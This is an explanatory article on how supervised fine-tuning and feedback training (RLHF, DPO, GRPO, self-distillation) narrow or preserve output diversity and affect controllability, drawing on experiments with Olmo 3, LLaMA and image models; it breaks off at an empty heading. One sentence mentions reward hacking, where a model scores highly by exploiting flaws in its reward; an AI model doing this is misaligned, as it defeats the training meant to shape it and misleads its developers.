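# How reinforcement learning from feedback shapes diversity and controllability in generative models

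## What do feedback training, diversity and control mean for a generative model?

A generative model is a computer system that produces new text, images, sound or video, usually in response to a written request called a prompt. Examples include chatbots such as ChatGPT and programs that turn a sentence into a picture or a song. Developers build these models in two phases. First, a neural network learns the patterns in a very large data collection, which produces a base model. The second phase, post-training, includes everything after that. A large part of it is feedback training, in which people, other models or automatic checks score the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

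Feedback training did much to turn language models into usable assistants, but it has also drawn the complaint that models trained this way give everyone much the same answer. Researchers disagree about how much variety is lost, which stage of training causes the loss, and whether a model with a narrower range is easier or harder to direct. They disagree partly because "diversity" and "control" each refer to several properties, which can change in opposite directions.

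### A distribution that training reshapes

For each prompt, a generative model assigns a probability to every possible output and generates by drawing one at random from that distribution. A language model does this one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn.

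Suppose the prompt is "Name a fruit", and a model answers "apple" with probability 0.6, "banana" with 0.3 and "cherry" with 0.1. Training changes these probabilities, but they must sum to 1, so any probability that apple gains comes from banana or cherry. Developers want some shifts of this kind. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want a model to have information about the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

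### From base model to reward

A base model continues text, whether or not the continuation answers anything. In the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B base model continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It starts with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which the research institute Ai2 made by post-training Llama 3.1, answers in two sentences and stops.

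Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts together with good answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the example answer, and π is the probability that the model assigns to that token. If the model gives a token probability 0.5, the token adds 0.69 to the loss; at probability 0.01, it adds 4.6. The loss therefore falls as the model assigns more probability to the example answers. Base models learn from the same formula on different data, except that SFT leaves the prompt's tokens out of the sum. The model never produces its own answers during SFT.

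Writing good examples is slow, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on such comparisons. The SFT model produces two answers to a prompt, a rater picks one, and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to many thousands of these picks. The reward model gives each answer a single number, r. The usual assumption about how the numbers relate to the picks is the Bradley-Terry model:

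P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores mean a coin toss. A lead of 1 means that A wins about 73% of comparisons, and a lead of 3 means about 95%. Fitting the reward model consists of adjusting its scores until the raters' actual picks are as probable as possible under the formula. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. The formula also allows each answer just one underlying strength. If half the raters love an answer and half dislike it, the effect on its score is the same as if all of them had been undecided.

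In the reinforcement learning stage the model answers further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well and lowers that of answers that score badly. The quantity to maximise is:

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference model, π_ref, is the model from which this stage starts, normally the SFT model. The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as the trained model departs from the reference. A larger β holds the model closer. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, set it to 0.05 when they trained models to summarise posts from the website Reddit. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for having the penalty at all: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it has seen, and without a restraint the model may collapse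 onto a few high-scoring ones. So the standard recipe already contains a term that is meant to protect variety. (The best possible distribution under this objective has a known form, the reference model's probabilities reweighted by exp(r/β).)

These three stages can use much less data than training a base model. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern for them, used about 10,000 examples for SFT, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

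### KL divergence and its two directions

KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The KL divergence of P from Q measures how much more probable outputs drawn from P are under P than under Q. It is the average of this difference on a logarithmic scale. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it depends on which distribution the outputs are drawn from.

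If training changes the probabilities in the fruit example from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the model never answers "cherry" again. If the draws come from the trained model, the divergence is about 0.11. Cherry never appears in those draws, so its disappearance adds nothing directly to the divergence. If the draws come from the original model, the divergence is infinite, because one draw in ten is a cherry, to which the trained model gives zero probability.

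Researchers call KL(target ‖ model), which is averaged over draws from the target, the forward divergence, and KL(model ‖ target) the reverse. Lambert shows that SFT minimises the forward divergence from the example data to the model, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse divergence to the reward-weighted distribution mentioned above. Textbooks describe forward KL as "mode-covering" and reverse KL as "mode-seeking". A mode is a peak of probability, such as one common type of answer. Forward KL heavily penalises a model for leaving out anything in the target, while under reverse KL the model can settle on one peak and ignore others with little penalty.

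### Other ways to supply the feedback

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without a separate reward model. Their insight is that any trained model already implies a reward. Up to a constant that is the same for all answers to one prompt, the implied reward is β times the logarithm of how much more probable the trained model makes an answer than the reference model does. The constant cancels, because Bradley-Terry uses only differences, and what remains is a loss that a developer can compute straight from a pair in which raters preferred A to B:

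loss = −log σ( β · log( π(A) / π_ref(A) ) − β · log( π(B) / π_ref(B) ) )

Training widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer. It uses a fixed dataset of these answer pairs, so the model does not need to generate anything during training.

The rater can also be another language model. In this approach, called AI feedback, the model picks the better answer, often by reference to written principles. Anthropic's version, constitutional AI, is named after its list of principles. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more and one AI comparison less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, whereas AI labels are consistent but biased. AI labels are therefore more worrying for diversity, because noise tends to average out over a large data set and a consistent lean towards one kind of answer does not.

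A program can score the answer to a math problem or a piece of code. This verifiable reward is typically 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. GRPO, a common algorithm for this setting, samples a group of answers to one prompt and scores each against the rest of the group. A problem that the model always or never solves therefore provides no signal, so many developers keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Verifiable rewards are less open to reward hacking, in which a model scores highly by exploiting flaws in the reward. Lambert reports that the developers of many reasoning models have therefore dropped the KL penalty, which explicitly ties the model being trained to the reference model.

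Finished products combine these methods. In some 2026 recipes, developers first train a set of specialist models, each with SFT and extensive reinforcement learning in its own field. They then train a single model to match the specialists' token probabilities on text that the single model generates. Kimi K3 had nine such specialists, and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten. Comparing a base model with the finished product therefore reveals very little about which training stage caused which change, and finding out requires testing the versions in between.

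### Images and sound

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains, rather than building their output token by token. Recent image and video models increasingly use a variant called flow matching (*Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation*, 2026). In training, the developer blends a real image with random noise, (1 − t) · image + t · noise, and the network learns to predict the direction from the image to the noise. Many different pairs of image and noise could have produced the same blend, so the network learns the average direction. To generate a picture, a sampler starts with pure noise at t = 1 and takes small steps back along the predicted direction, with the prompt as an extra input at each step. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) use 40 steps in *Finite Difference Flow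 Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so here too a prompt corresponds to a distribution over outputs. *Flow2GAN* (2025) applies the same scheme to audio.

A reward model or an automatic check can score a finished picture, for instance on its appeal or on whether its lettering is legible. To train the model on this score, developers can use a version of DPO on pairs of images or, if the reward is a smooth function of the picture, directly compute which changes to the network would raise it. They can also use reinforcement learning, which *SuperFlow* (2025) formulates as a chain of denoising decisions with a reward only after the last one. Reinforcement learning needs some randomness along the chain to discover what works better, and a standard flow sampler has none after the starting noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues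 (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, therefore add fresh noise at each step in a way that preserves the model's overall distribution. McAllister and colleagues generate two slightly different pictures from the same starting noise and shift the model towards the better one. They also point out that base training constrains the whole distribution of pictures, while a reward constrains only what it measures. For example, style and composition can drift if the reward scores only lettering.

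### Measuring diversity

Kirk and colleagues measure diversity in two ways. For per-prompt diversity, they draw 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts, score the variety within each set of 16, and average the scores. For across-prompt diversity, they take one output for each prompt and score the variety of the 500 together. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question has no per-prompt diversity, even if its answers to different questions vary widely. Low across-prompt diversity suggests habits of wording or content that recur whatever the question.

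Both quantities require a way to score a set of outputs. The simplest method counts distinct word sequences, usually one to five tokens long, and corrects for text length. Another uses a network to convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The score is the average distance between embeddings. A third method uses an entailment model to judge whether a sentence from one output implies or contradicts a sentence from another. Contradictions raise the set's score, and implications lower it. The Vendi score turns the similarities between embeddings into an effective number of different outputs. For 16 texts, it ranges from 1 if all are identical to 16 if they have nothing in common.

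Collision probability, the easiest measure to interpret, is the chance that two independent draws for the same prompt match. With fruit probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. Its inverse is the effective number of choices, because n equally likely answers match with probability 1/n. Here that number is about 2.2, compared with exactly 3 if the three fruits were equally likely. After training removes cherry and leaves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the collision probability rises to 0.58 and the effective number of choices falls to 1.7.

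Long texts almost never match word for word, so Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, also define a version of collision probability that scores similarity from 0 to 1 instead of requiring exact matches. They then divide the model's collision probability by that of a target, such as the answers real people gave to a survey. A ratio above 1 indicates diversity collapse, which they and many others call mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means that the model's answers are more varied than the target's. The ratio is useful because it detects excess diversity, which is often treated as an improvement. The three researchers also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities cannot exceed the square root of the forward KL divergence from target to model, so a model that fits the target closely enough must closely match its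 diversity.

A model's output can become more diverse by one measure and less diverse by another. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared stories written by versions of Ai2's open model Olmo 3 from different stages of training. Between the base model and the finished reasoning model, the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The later stories were more similar in content even though their wording was more varied.

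Scores also depend on sampling settings such as temperature, which sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before each draw. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens. Kirk and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and Karouzos and colleagues at 0.6, so scores from the two studies are not directly comparable, even where both use the same formula.

None of these measures accounts for quality unless the researcher builds it in, so a model that gives 16 different wrong answers to a multiplication problem would count as diverse. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) use 22 tasks that have many valid answers and a program to check them. They draw 100 outputs per prompt and count the distinct valid ones, a number they call the yield. A model with 50 valid outputs, 40 of them distinct, has a yield of 40, while a more reliable model with 95 valid outputs, only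 20 of them distinct, has a yield of 20. Karouzos and colleagues compute embedding distance twice, over all outputs and over the correct ones alone. The difference between the two reflects variety among errors, which few users would value.

### Whose control?

Both the user who prompts a generative model and the organisation that trains it can have control over it. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish between different kinds of user control.

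Often the user only wants the model to do what the prompt asks, such as write a sonnet with fourteen lines or draw a picture with three cats. One good output is enough for this, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on good outputs does well, even if it produces only a few different ones.

Adapting to examples also requires a model to change its probabilities based on information that was not in its training. For instance, a user who wants an email in their own style may supply some earlier messages. Sorensen and colleagues call this in-context steerability. In an older use of examples, a few translated sentences at the top of a prompt merely bring out an ability to translate that the model already has. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish the two uses, and a model can be excellent at one and poor at the other.

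Sometimes a user wants a model's outputs to follow a particular distribution. To simulate a survey in which 60% of people answer yes, for example, the model should answer yes in about 60% of draws. If it always answers yes, it gives the most likely answer for each respondent but misrepresents the population. Sorensen and colleagues call matching these proportions distributional alignment. They distinguish it from coverage, the ability to produce many of the valid outputs in any proportions. Control over proportions depends on diversity, because a model that can no longer produce a particular output cannot produce it one time in ten on request.

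Developers control a model's default behaviour by choosing the example answers, the raters, the reward and the value of β. Some also publish the behaviour they intend, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in its constitution for the model Claude. Anthropic has also experimented with letting groups of outsiders write the principles. Rafailov and colleagues call this control over general behaviour "steerability" when they describe preference training as a way to gain it. Sorensen and colleagues use the word in its more common sense, for how far outputs change as intended when a user gives instructions or examples.

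Giving developers more control over a model can leave users with less. Training a chatbot to be reliably warm and cautious gives its developer more control over its default behavior, but may make it harder for a novelist to get a convincingly cruel villain from it. Developers can also control a model's behavior without training, through a system prompt, a block of instructions that precedes the conversation and that the user normally does not see. Lambert's example is a system prompt that tells a chatbot to always answer in the style of a pirate.

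## Does feedback training narrow text more than supervised training does?

To separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and feedback training, researchers have trained the same model both ways or tested checkpoints from successive training stages. In the best-known experiment, feedback training left outputs much less varied than SFT did, but in a larger, more recent one, most of the loss of variety occurred during SFT. The source of the SFT examples probably explains much of the difference.

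### One model, trained both ways

Kirk and colleagues published the first controlled comparison. They started from LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with seven billion parameters. They used about 120,000 Reddit posts with human-written summaries for SFT, and about 64,000 human choices between two summaries for RLHF. They also tried best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one. This method applies the raters' preferences without changing the SFT model's probabilities, so it helps show whether a loss of variety comes from the preferences or from the reinforcement learning.

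GPT-4 judged quality by comparing each summary with the human one. RLHF did better than SFT on Reddit posts and on news articles, which the summary training had not included. Best-of-16 did better still, but it had to generate 16 summaries for each one it delivered. In a second task, following general instructions, RLHF beat both alternatives. It did much better than SFT on the least familiar prompts, which asked for several steps at once.

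But the RLHF model's summaries were less varied than the SFT model's. When the models wrote 16 summaries of the same post, the RLHF model's were much more alike in both wording and meaning. The gap was small when each model wrote one summary for each of 500 posts. Kirk and colleagues took even this small across-prompt loss as evidence that RLHF pulls a model towards one style whatever it is summarising. Best-of-16 had about as much across-prompt diversity as SFT, or more, so the raters' preferences alone cannot explain that loss. The main results do not include best-of-16 in the per-prompt comparison, so the preferences may still have contributed to the much larger loss there.

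RLHF did not reduce diversity on every measure or in every task. The models were about equally diverse on the entailment measure, which is based on contradictions between outputs. Initial tests on the instruction task also showed no meaningful difference between SFT and RLHF. Kirk and colleagues suspect this is because their measures suit short texts, while answers to instructions are long and RLHF makes them longer. SFT may also have already narrowed the instruction model, leaving less diversity for RLHF to remove. The training examples for the instruction task all came from a single OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, whereas people wrote the Reddit summaries. Kirk and colleagues did not test this explanation, but later results make it plausible.

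In the experiment, a stronger KL penalty (a larger β) lowered both quality and per-prompt diversity. This is surprising because the penalty keeps the model closer to the SFT model, whose summaries varied more.

### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

Ai2 releases the intermediate versions of Olmo 3, so outsiders can measure what each training stage changed. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions with seven billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. They drew 16 outputs per prompt and measured their diversity by distinct word sequences, embedding distance, entailment and the Vendi score.

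The versions form three lines, all trained from the same base model. SFT for the Think line used about 2.3 million worked solutions from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two other models that reason in writing before they answer. SFT for the Instruct line, which answers directly, used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through DPO and then a form of GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. The third line, six RL-Zero models, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

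The table shows how much of the base model's embedding distance each stage added or removed, in percentage points averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different outputs in a set, was about 3.4 for 16 outputs from the base model and about 1.8 for 16 from the finished Think or Instruct model.

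For the Instruct row, the SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. The first round of SFT had cut diversity to 38% of the base level, and the second, on broader data, raised it to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues had no model trained directly from the base on the Instruct examples, so it is unclear how much diversity such a model would have lost.

DPO removed far more diversity from Instruct than from Think, partly because Think had little left. But it also removed a larger share of what remained, over a third for Instruct and about a tenth for Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model has collapsed, the preferred and rejected answers both lie close to its usual answer, so the DPO loss gives only a weak training signal. They did not test this explanation separately. The preference data also differed, since Instruct's included longer conversations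 and extra pairs that a GPT model had judged.

The final reinforcement learning stage changed average diversity little, but on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it reduced Instruct's diversity by a further 37% of the base model's level.

RL-Zero's 93% may understate how much reinforcement learning reduces variety, because these models also improved much less. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on a single attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. None of them was rewarded for creative writing, so nothing in their training pushed them to write different stories. They kept almost all of the base model's variety in stories, and an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Think and Instruct won more than 97% of such comparisons, but their effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Variety also depended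 on the reward, with RL-Zero models keeping 99% of the base diversity when rewarded for following instructions and 88% when rewarded for working code.

RL-Zero is also weak evidence about RLHF as Kirk and colleagues tested it, because its rewards came from automatic checks rather than a model of human preferences. In Olmo 3, preferences enter mainly through DPO, which caused the Instruct line to drop 23 points.

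Think reasons before it answers, which could in principle narrow its outputs towards one conclusion. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by suppressing the reasoning. Accuracy fell, by 32% on the hardest mathematics and coding tests, but diversity did not return, apart from small increases on stories and on one instruction test. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) found much the same with 20 models. With ordinary prompts, two characters drawn from a model's stories shared a first name 7.3% of the time on average, and turning on a model's reasoning mode left its range of names just as narrow.

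### Fewer errors or fewer good answers?

Suppose a base model answers a mathematics problem 16 times and gets eight answers right and eight wrong, each wrong in a different way. Training that corrects the errors will make the answers more alike without removing any correct method. Karouzos and colleagues therefore count only the loss of diversity among correct outputs as real narrowing.

The share of the loss that came from real narrowing varied widely by task. It was 83% on IFEval, where a program checks whether an answer follows instructions about its format, and 57% to 64% in mathematics. It was 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and less than 10% on HumanEval, another programming test. The HumanEval figure may understate the narrowing because it comes from text embeddings. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of the programs instead, Think's correct solutions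 were much alike, while those of the base and RL-Zero models varied.

The lost variety can matter even where most answers are correct. A user can sample 16 answers to a problem and take the most common one, but this helps only if the attempts fail independently. This method raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points and Think's by 0.4. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, also found that SFT improved a reasoning model's first attempt while making repeated attempts less useful.

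Stories and contested questions have no set of correct answers, so nobody can divide their diversity losses in this way. Some of the largest losses occurred on these tasks. Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity on PRISM, a collection of conversations about contested values. Yet the entailment scores show that its answers on PRISM still contradicted each other more often than they agreed. Either the model kept several viewpoints but phrased them more similarly, or it was merely inconsistent. The measure does not distinguish between these possibilities.

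### Narrower than the base model, or narrower than people?

A base model is a convenient baseline but a questionable ideal, since some of its variety is rambling and error. Skobelev and colleagues instead compare a model with the source of its SFT examples. They divide the model's collision probability by the source's, which gives a ratio above 1 when the model repeats itself more than the source does. They find that SFT has no inherent tendency to make a model more or less repetitive than its source.

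Their argument begins with the choice of a single token. Let p be the target's probabilities and b the model's average error over many training runs on fresh samples. Then

average ratio = 1 + (variance + Σ b² + 2 Σ p·b) / Σ p²

The variance measures how much the model's probabilities differ from one run to the next. Neither the variance nor the squared error can be negative, so both can only increase repetition. The last term is positive if the errors add probability mainly to tokens that are already common in the target, and negative if they add it mainly to rare ones.

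The earlier fruit distribution can serve as the target, with probabilities of 0.6 for apple, 0.3 for banana and 0.1 for cherry, and a collision probability of 0.46. A model that learns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 moves 0.1 from banana to apple. Its squared error is 0.02 and its last term is 0.06, so its collision probability rises to 0.54. This is diversity collapse, because the model's output is more repetitive than the target. A model that learns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 moves 0.1 from apple to cherry. Its squared error is also 0.02, but its last term is −0.10, so its collision probability falls to 0.38 and its output is more varied than the target.

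In symbols, the bound that Skobelev and colleagues prove on the size of the gap is:

|C(target) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(target ‖ model)

C is the collision probability, or the average similarity of two outputs on a scale from 0 to 1. Because C is an average over pairs of outputs, its values under two distributions differ by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of pairs, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Pinsker's inequality caps that distance at the square root of half the KL divergence between the distributions of pairs. For independent draws, this divergence is twice that of a single draw, so the difference in C is at most the square root of the single-draw divergence.

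The theorem assumes that both outputs in a pair are independent draws for the same prompt, and that the same similarity score applies to model and target. It assumes nothing about how the model was trained. The bound is useful only when the divergence is small, which the theorem does not guarantee. A divergence of 0.01 limits the gap to at most 0.1. But divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer, so an average of 0.01 per token reaches 1 after 100 tokens, at which point the bound allows any gap.

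The answer therefore depends largely on experiments. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small chat models from the Gemma and Qwen families on answers to three large opinion surveys. Before this training, real respondents typically gave about 1.6 to 2.9 times as many effective answers as three of the models did. Beyond roughly 3,000 training examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for all 12 combinations of model and survey. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to the human level, but fine-tuning on a small dataset raised its ratio on one survey to 2.22 before more data brought it back down.

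For computer programs, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. The two Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did, and the two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Training on human solutions moved all four medians closer to the human level.

These conditions favoured SFT. Many people had answered each survey question, so the data showed directly how opinion was spread. A typical SFT dataset for a chatbot has only one answer to each prompt, so the model has to learn from other prompts how much answers should vary. The four models had also already been through post-training, so in most of the survey tests SFT was restoring diversity lost earlier.

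Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, a set of instructions with example answers from an OpenAI model, and measured how much outputs for the same prompt overlapped in words and phrases, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher scores mean more repetition. For story continuations, the scores of five models roughly doubled or rose even further, with Mistral's 12-billion-parameter model going from 11.4 to 22.5. The exception was Qwen-3-8B, which went from 24.9 to 22.3. It had already been through post-training, and before this fine-tuning it kept trying to reason through the stories. On short instructions, all six models became more repetitive, and four of the scores more than tripled.

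Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the narrowing to two processes. The first, which they call ignorance, is that the model learns the common patterns in the examples and neglects the rare ones. The second, forgetting, is that it loses some of the range it acquired in base training. They support this with two alternatives to the usual loss, both of which made the outputs more varied. One gives extra weight to tokens that the model predicts poorly, and the other reduces the pressure on the model to be certain. The extra weighting lowered Mistral's story score from 22.5 to 16.8, where lower means more varied, while quality fell only from 4.8 to 4.7 out of 5.

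The two findings are compatible, because Klypa and Cherednichenko compare their models with the base model, while Skobelev and colleagues compare theirs with the people who supplied the examples. A model can lose half its variety and still get closer to the variety of its training examples, if those examples vary little. Klypa and Cherednichenko did not measure how varied the Alpaca answers are, so their results cannot show whether the models ended up less varied than their examples. Still, training on the same data with different loss functions preserved more variety at almost the same quality, so some of the variety lost in ordinary SFT could probably be kept.

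### Where the examples come from

Other experiments change the source of the examples and keep the method fixed. *Learning by Surprise* (2024) reports that over repeated rounds of fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B's text became steadily less varied when the model learned from AI-generated documents, but not when it learned only from human ones. The number of different sources matters as well as the quality of the machine-written examples. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found that AI-generated examples from diverse sources reduced the collapse in variety. This fits the Olmo 3 results, where diversity fell most steeply after training on examples from two teacher models and partly recovered after training on a wider mixture.

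A small part of the data sometimes seems to have a very large effect. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, used five variants of the prompt "Write a story." to collect 20,000 stories from four models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Ai2. They found that 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of 11 words, which included the names Elias, Mara and Elara and the word "clockmaker". More than half had a lighthouse. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels.

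Ai2 publishes Olmo 3's training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source. The words were rare in the base model's data. In post-training, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained any of them, or less than 4%. Their share rose from stage to stage:

| Stage | Stories in the training data | Share with one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO (preferred answers only) | 6,876 | 8.0% |
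| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

Frequency alone apparently does not explain why the pattern became dominant. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from adult content and copyrighted characters, both common in the post-training stories, and so towards inoffensive stories about lighthouse keepers. The rising share in the later stages suggests that feedback training contributed, but does not prove it. Over two thirds of the stories with these words were in the SFT data, and Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain the model without those stories or compare stories from the intermediate versions. The 4% may also be a misleading baseline, because much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction, and lighthouse keepers may be far more common among answers to a bare request for a story.

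### What preference training adds

A training stage can affect the diversity of word choices and of whole answers differently. A model can vary its synonyms at every step and still tell the same plot, or it can pick one of ten plots in the first sentence and then continue with near certainty. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measured both kinds of diversity after each stage of a controlled pipeline and found that SFT and reward-based training affect them differently. In their review of such work, Mozo Quesada and colleagues associate SFT with less variety in token choices, and preference training with a large drop in the variety of whole outputs. They also cite a study by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. In one test after preference training, all the answers to a given question had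 the same meaning for between 40% and 79% of the questions.

Most such scores treat any difference between outputs as diversity. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, looked more specifically for consistent differences between people in how they understand a concept. Someone who pictures optimism as yellow will probably choose a similar colour if asked again, while another person may choose blue both times. Murthy and colleagues simulated 150 people with each model by giving it different personal descriptions or raising the temperature. They asked every simulated person for two colours for each of 199 words, then compared the variation within individuals with the variation between them.

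Real people scored 15.82 on this measure, and no model came close. Models with preference training scored about 0.5 lower than their counterparts without it. This drop is small compared with the gap to the human score, so most of the gap existed before preference training. In a second task, the models judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. Preference training also lowered the estimated chance that a simulated population held more than one concept of the same thing, by about 8 percentage points. The simulated people disagreed with one another at least as often as real people do, but their disagreements mostly did not form distinct points of view.

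The comparison has weaknesses as a test of preference training. Four of the five pairs of models used AI feedback, all the models had seven billion parameters, and the pair built on Google's Gemma often went against the trend. The two models in a pair generally shared a base model but not necessarily the rest of their training data, so differences in that data could explain part of the effect.

### A model that imitates itself

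Self-distillation has features of both imitation and feedback training. One model serves as both teacher and student. The student attempts a problem, and the teacher, which can also see a correct solution, assigns probabilities to each token of the attempt. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student learns from its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, but gets guidance on every token instead of one score for the whole answer.

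Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, compare the best possible result of each method when both have a KL penalty:

reinforcement learning: π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β )

self-distillation: π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( s(y) / (1 + β) )

Here s(y) is the average increase in the log-probability of answer y when the model sees a correct solution. If two correct answers earn the same reward, reinforcement learning multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, which preserves the ratio between them. Self-distillation preserves it only if the sample solutions support both answers equally. The solutions usually favor one answer because they come from the model's own successful attempts, which tend to resemble its most common approach.

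Suppose one correct method starts out three times as likely as another, and seeing a solution raises the common method's log-probability by 1.0 on average and the rarer method's by 0.2. With β at zero, the ratio grows from 3 to 3 · exp(0.8), or about 6.7. An even larger share of the sample solutions then uses the common method, and the next round of training starts from a model that favors it more strongly.

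Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this with a small Qwen model that had to find routes through a network of words. Each branch contained words of one kind, such as birds or fruits, so they could count how many kinds of route the model tried in 64 attempts. The model tried the fewest kinds after self-distillation, fewer than after GRPO, although self-distillation matched or beat GRPO on single attempts in the standard test and on larger networks. It failed completely on networks where some routes were blocked. On science questions, it also did better than GRPO on the first attempt but gained less from further attempts. GRPO's attempts were not especially varied either until Nicolicioiu and colleagues added a reward for trying different routes.

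### When each method narrows more

SFT tends to narrow a model more than feedback training does when it starts from a base model and its examples come from only one or two sources, as in Olmo 3's Think line. Using too few examples can have a similar effect, as it did for Qwen3.5-2B. Feedback training tends to narrow a model more when the model's output is still varied after SFT. This was the case with the Reddit summaries, which people had written, and in the Instruct line, where SFT on broader data had restored some variety before DPO removed it.

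The order of the stages also matters. Think and Instruct lost variety at different stages, but both ended with about a third of the base model's variety. Broadening the SFT examples may therefore only delay the loss until preference training. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks removed the least variety on average, but mostly in models that had improved less or had already narrowed.

None of these experiments varied the SFT source and the feedback method independently. A decisive test would run SFT on several copies of one base model, using answers from a different number of writers for each copy, then apply the same preference training to all of them and compare the results at equal quality.

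## Why does maximising a reward narrow a model's outputs?

Feedback training can narrow a model's outputs for two reasons. The distribution with the best score may be narrow, so that even perfect training would lose variety. Or training may miss that distribution and produce a narrower one. The best distribution under a KL penalty has an exact formula, which can help separate the two reasons.

### Without a KL penalty

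For a single prompt, the average reward is Σ π(y) · r(y), the sum of each output's probability times its reward. Moving probability from a lower-scoring output to a higher-scoring one always raises this sum, so at the maximum only the top-scoring outputs have any probability. If one output scores highest, the reward-maximising model produces it every time. A single top-scoring output is likely when a reward model does the scoring, because its scores are continuous and exact ties are rare. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) concludes that maximising reward alone unavoidably leads to a collapsed distribution.

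Ties are normal with verifiable rewards, since every correct answer scores 1. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that every distribution over the correct answers is equally good under this objective. A model that always gives the same correct proof has an average reward of 1, and so does a model that divides its probability evenly among a hundred correct proofs. The objective contains no term for variety, so the distribution the model learns depends on the path training takes.

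### How an early lead grows

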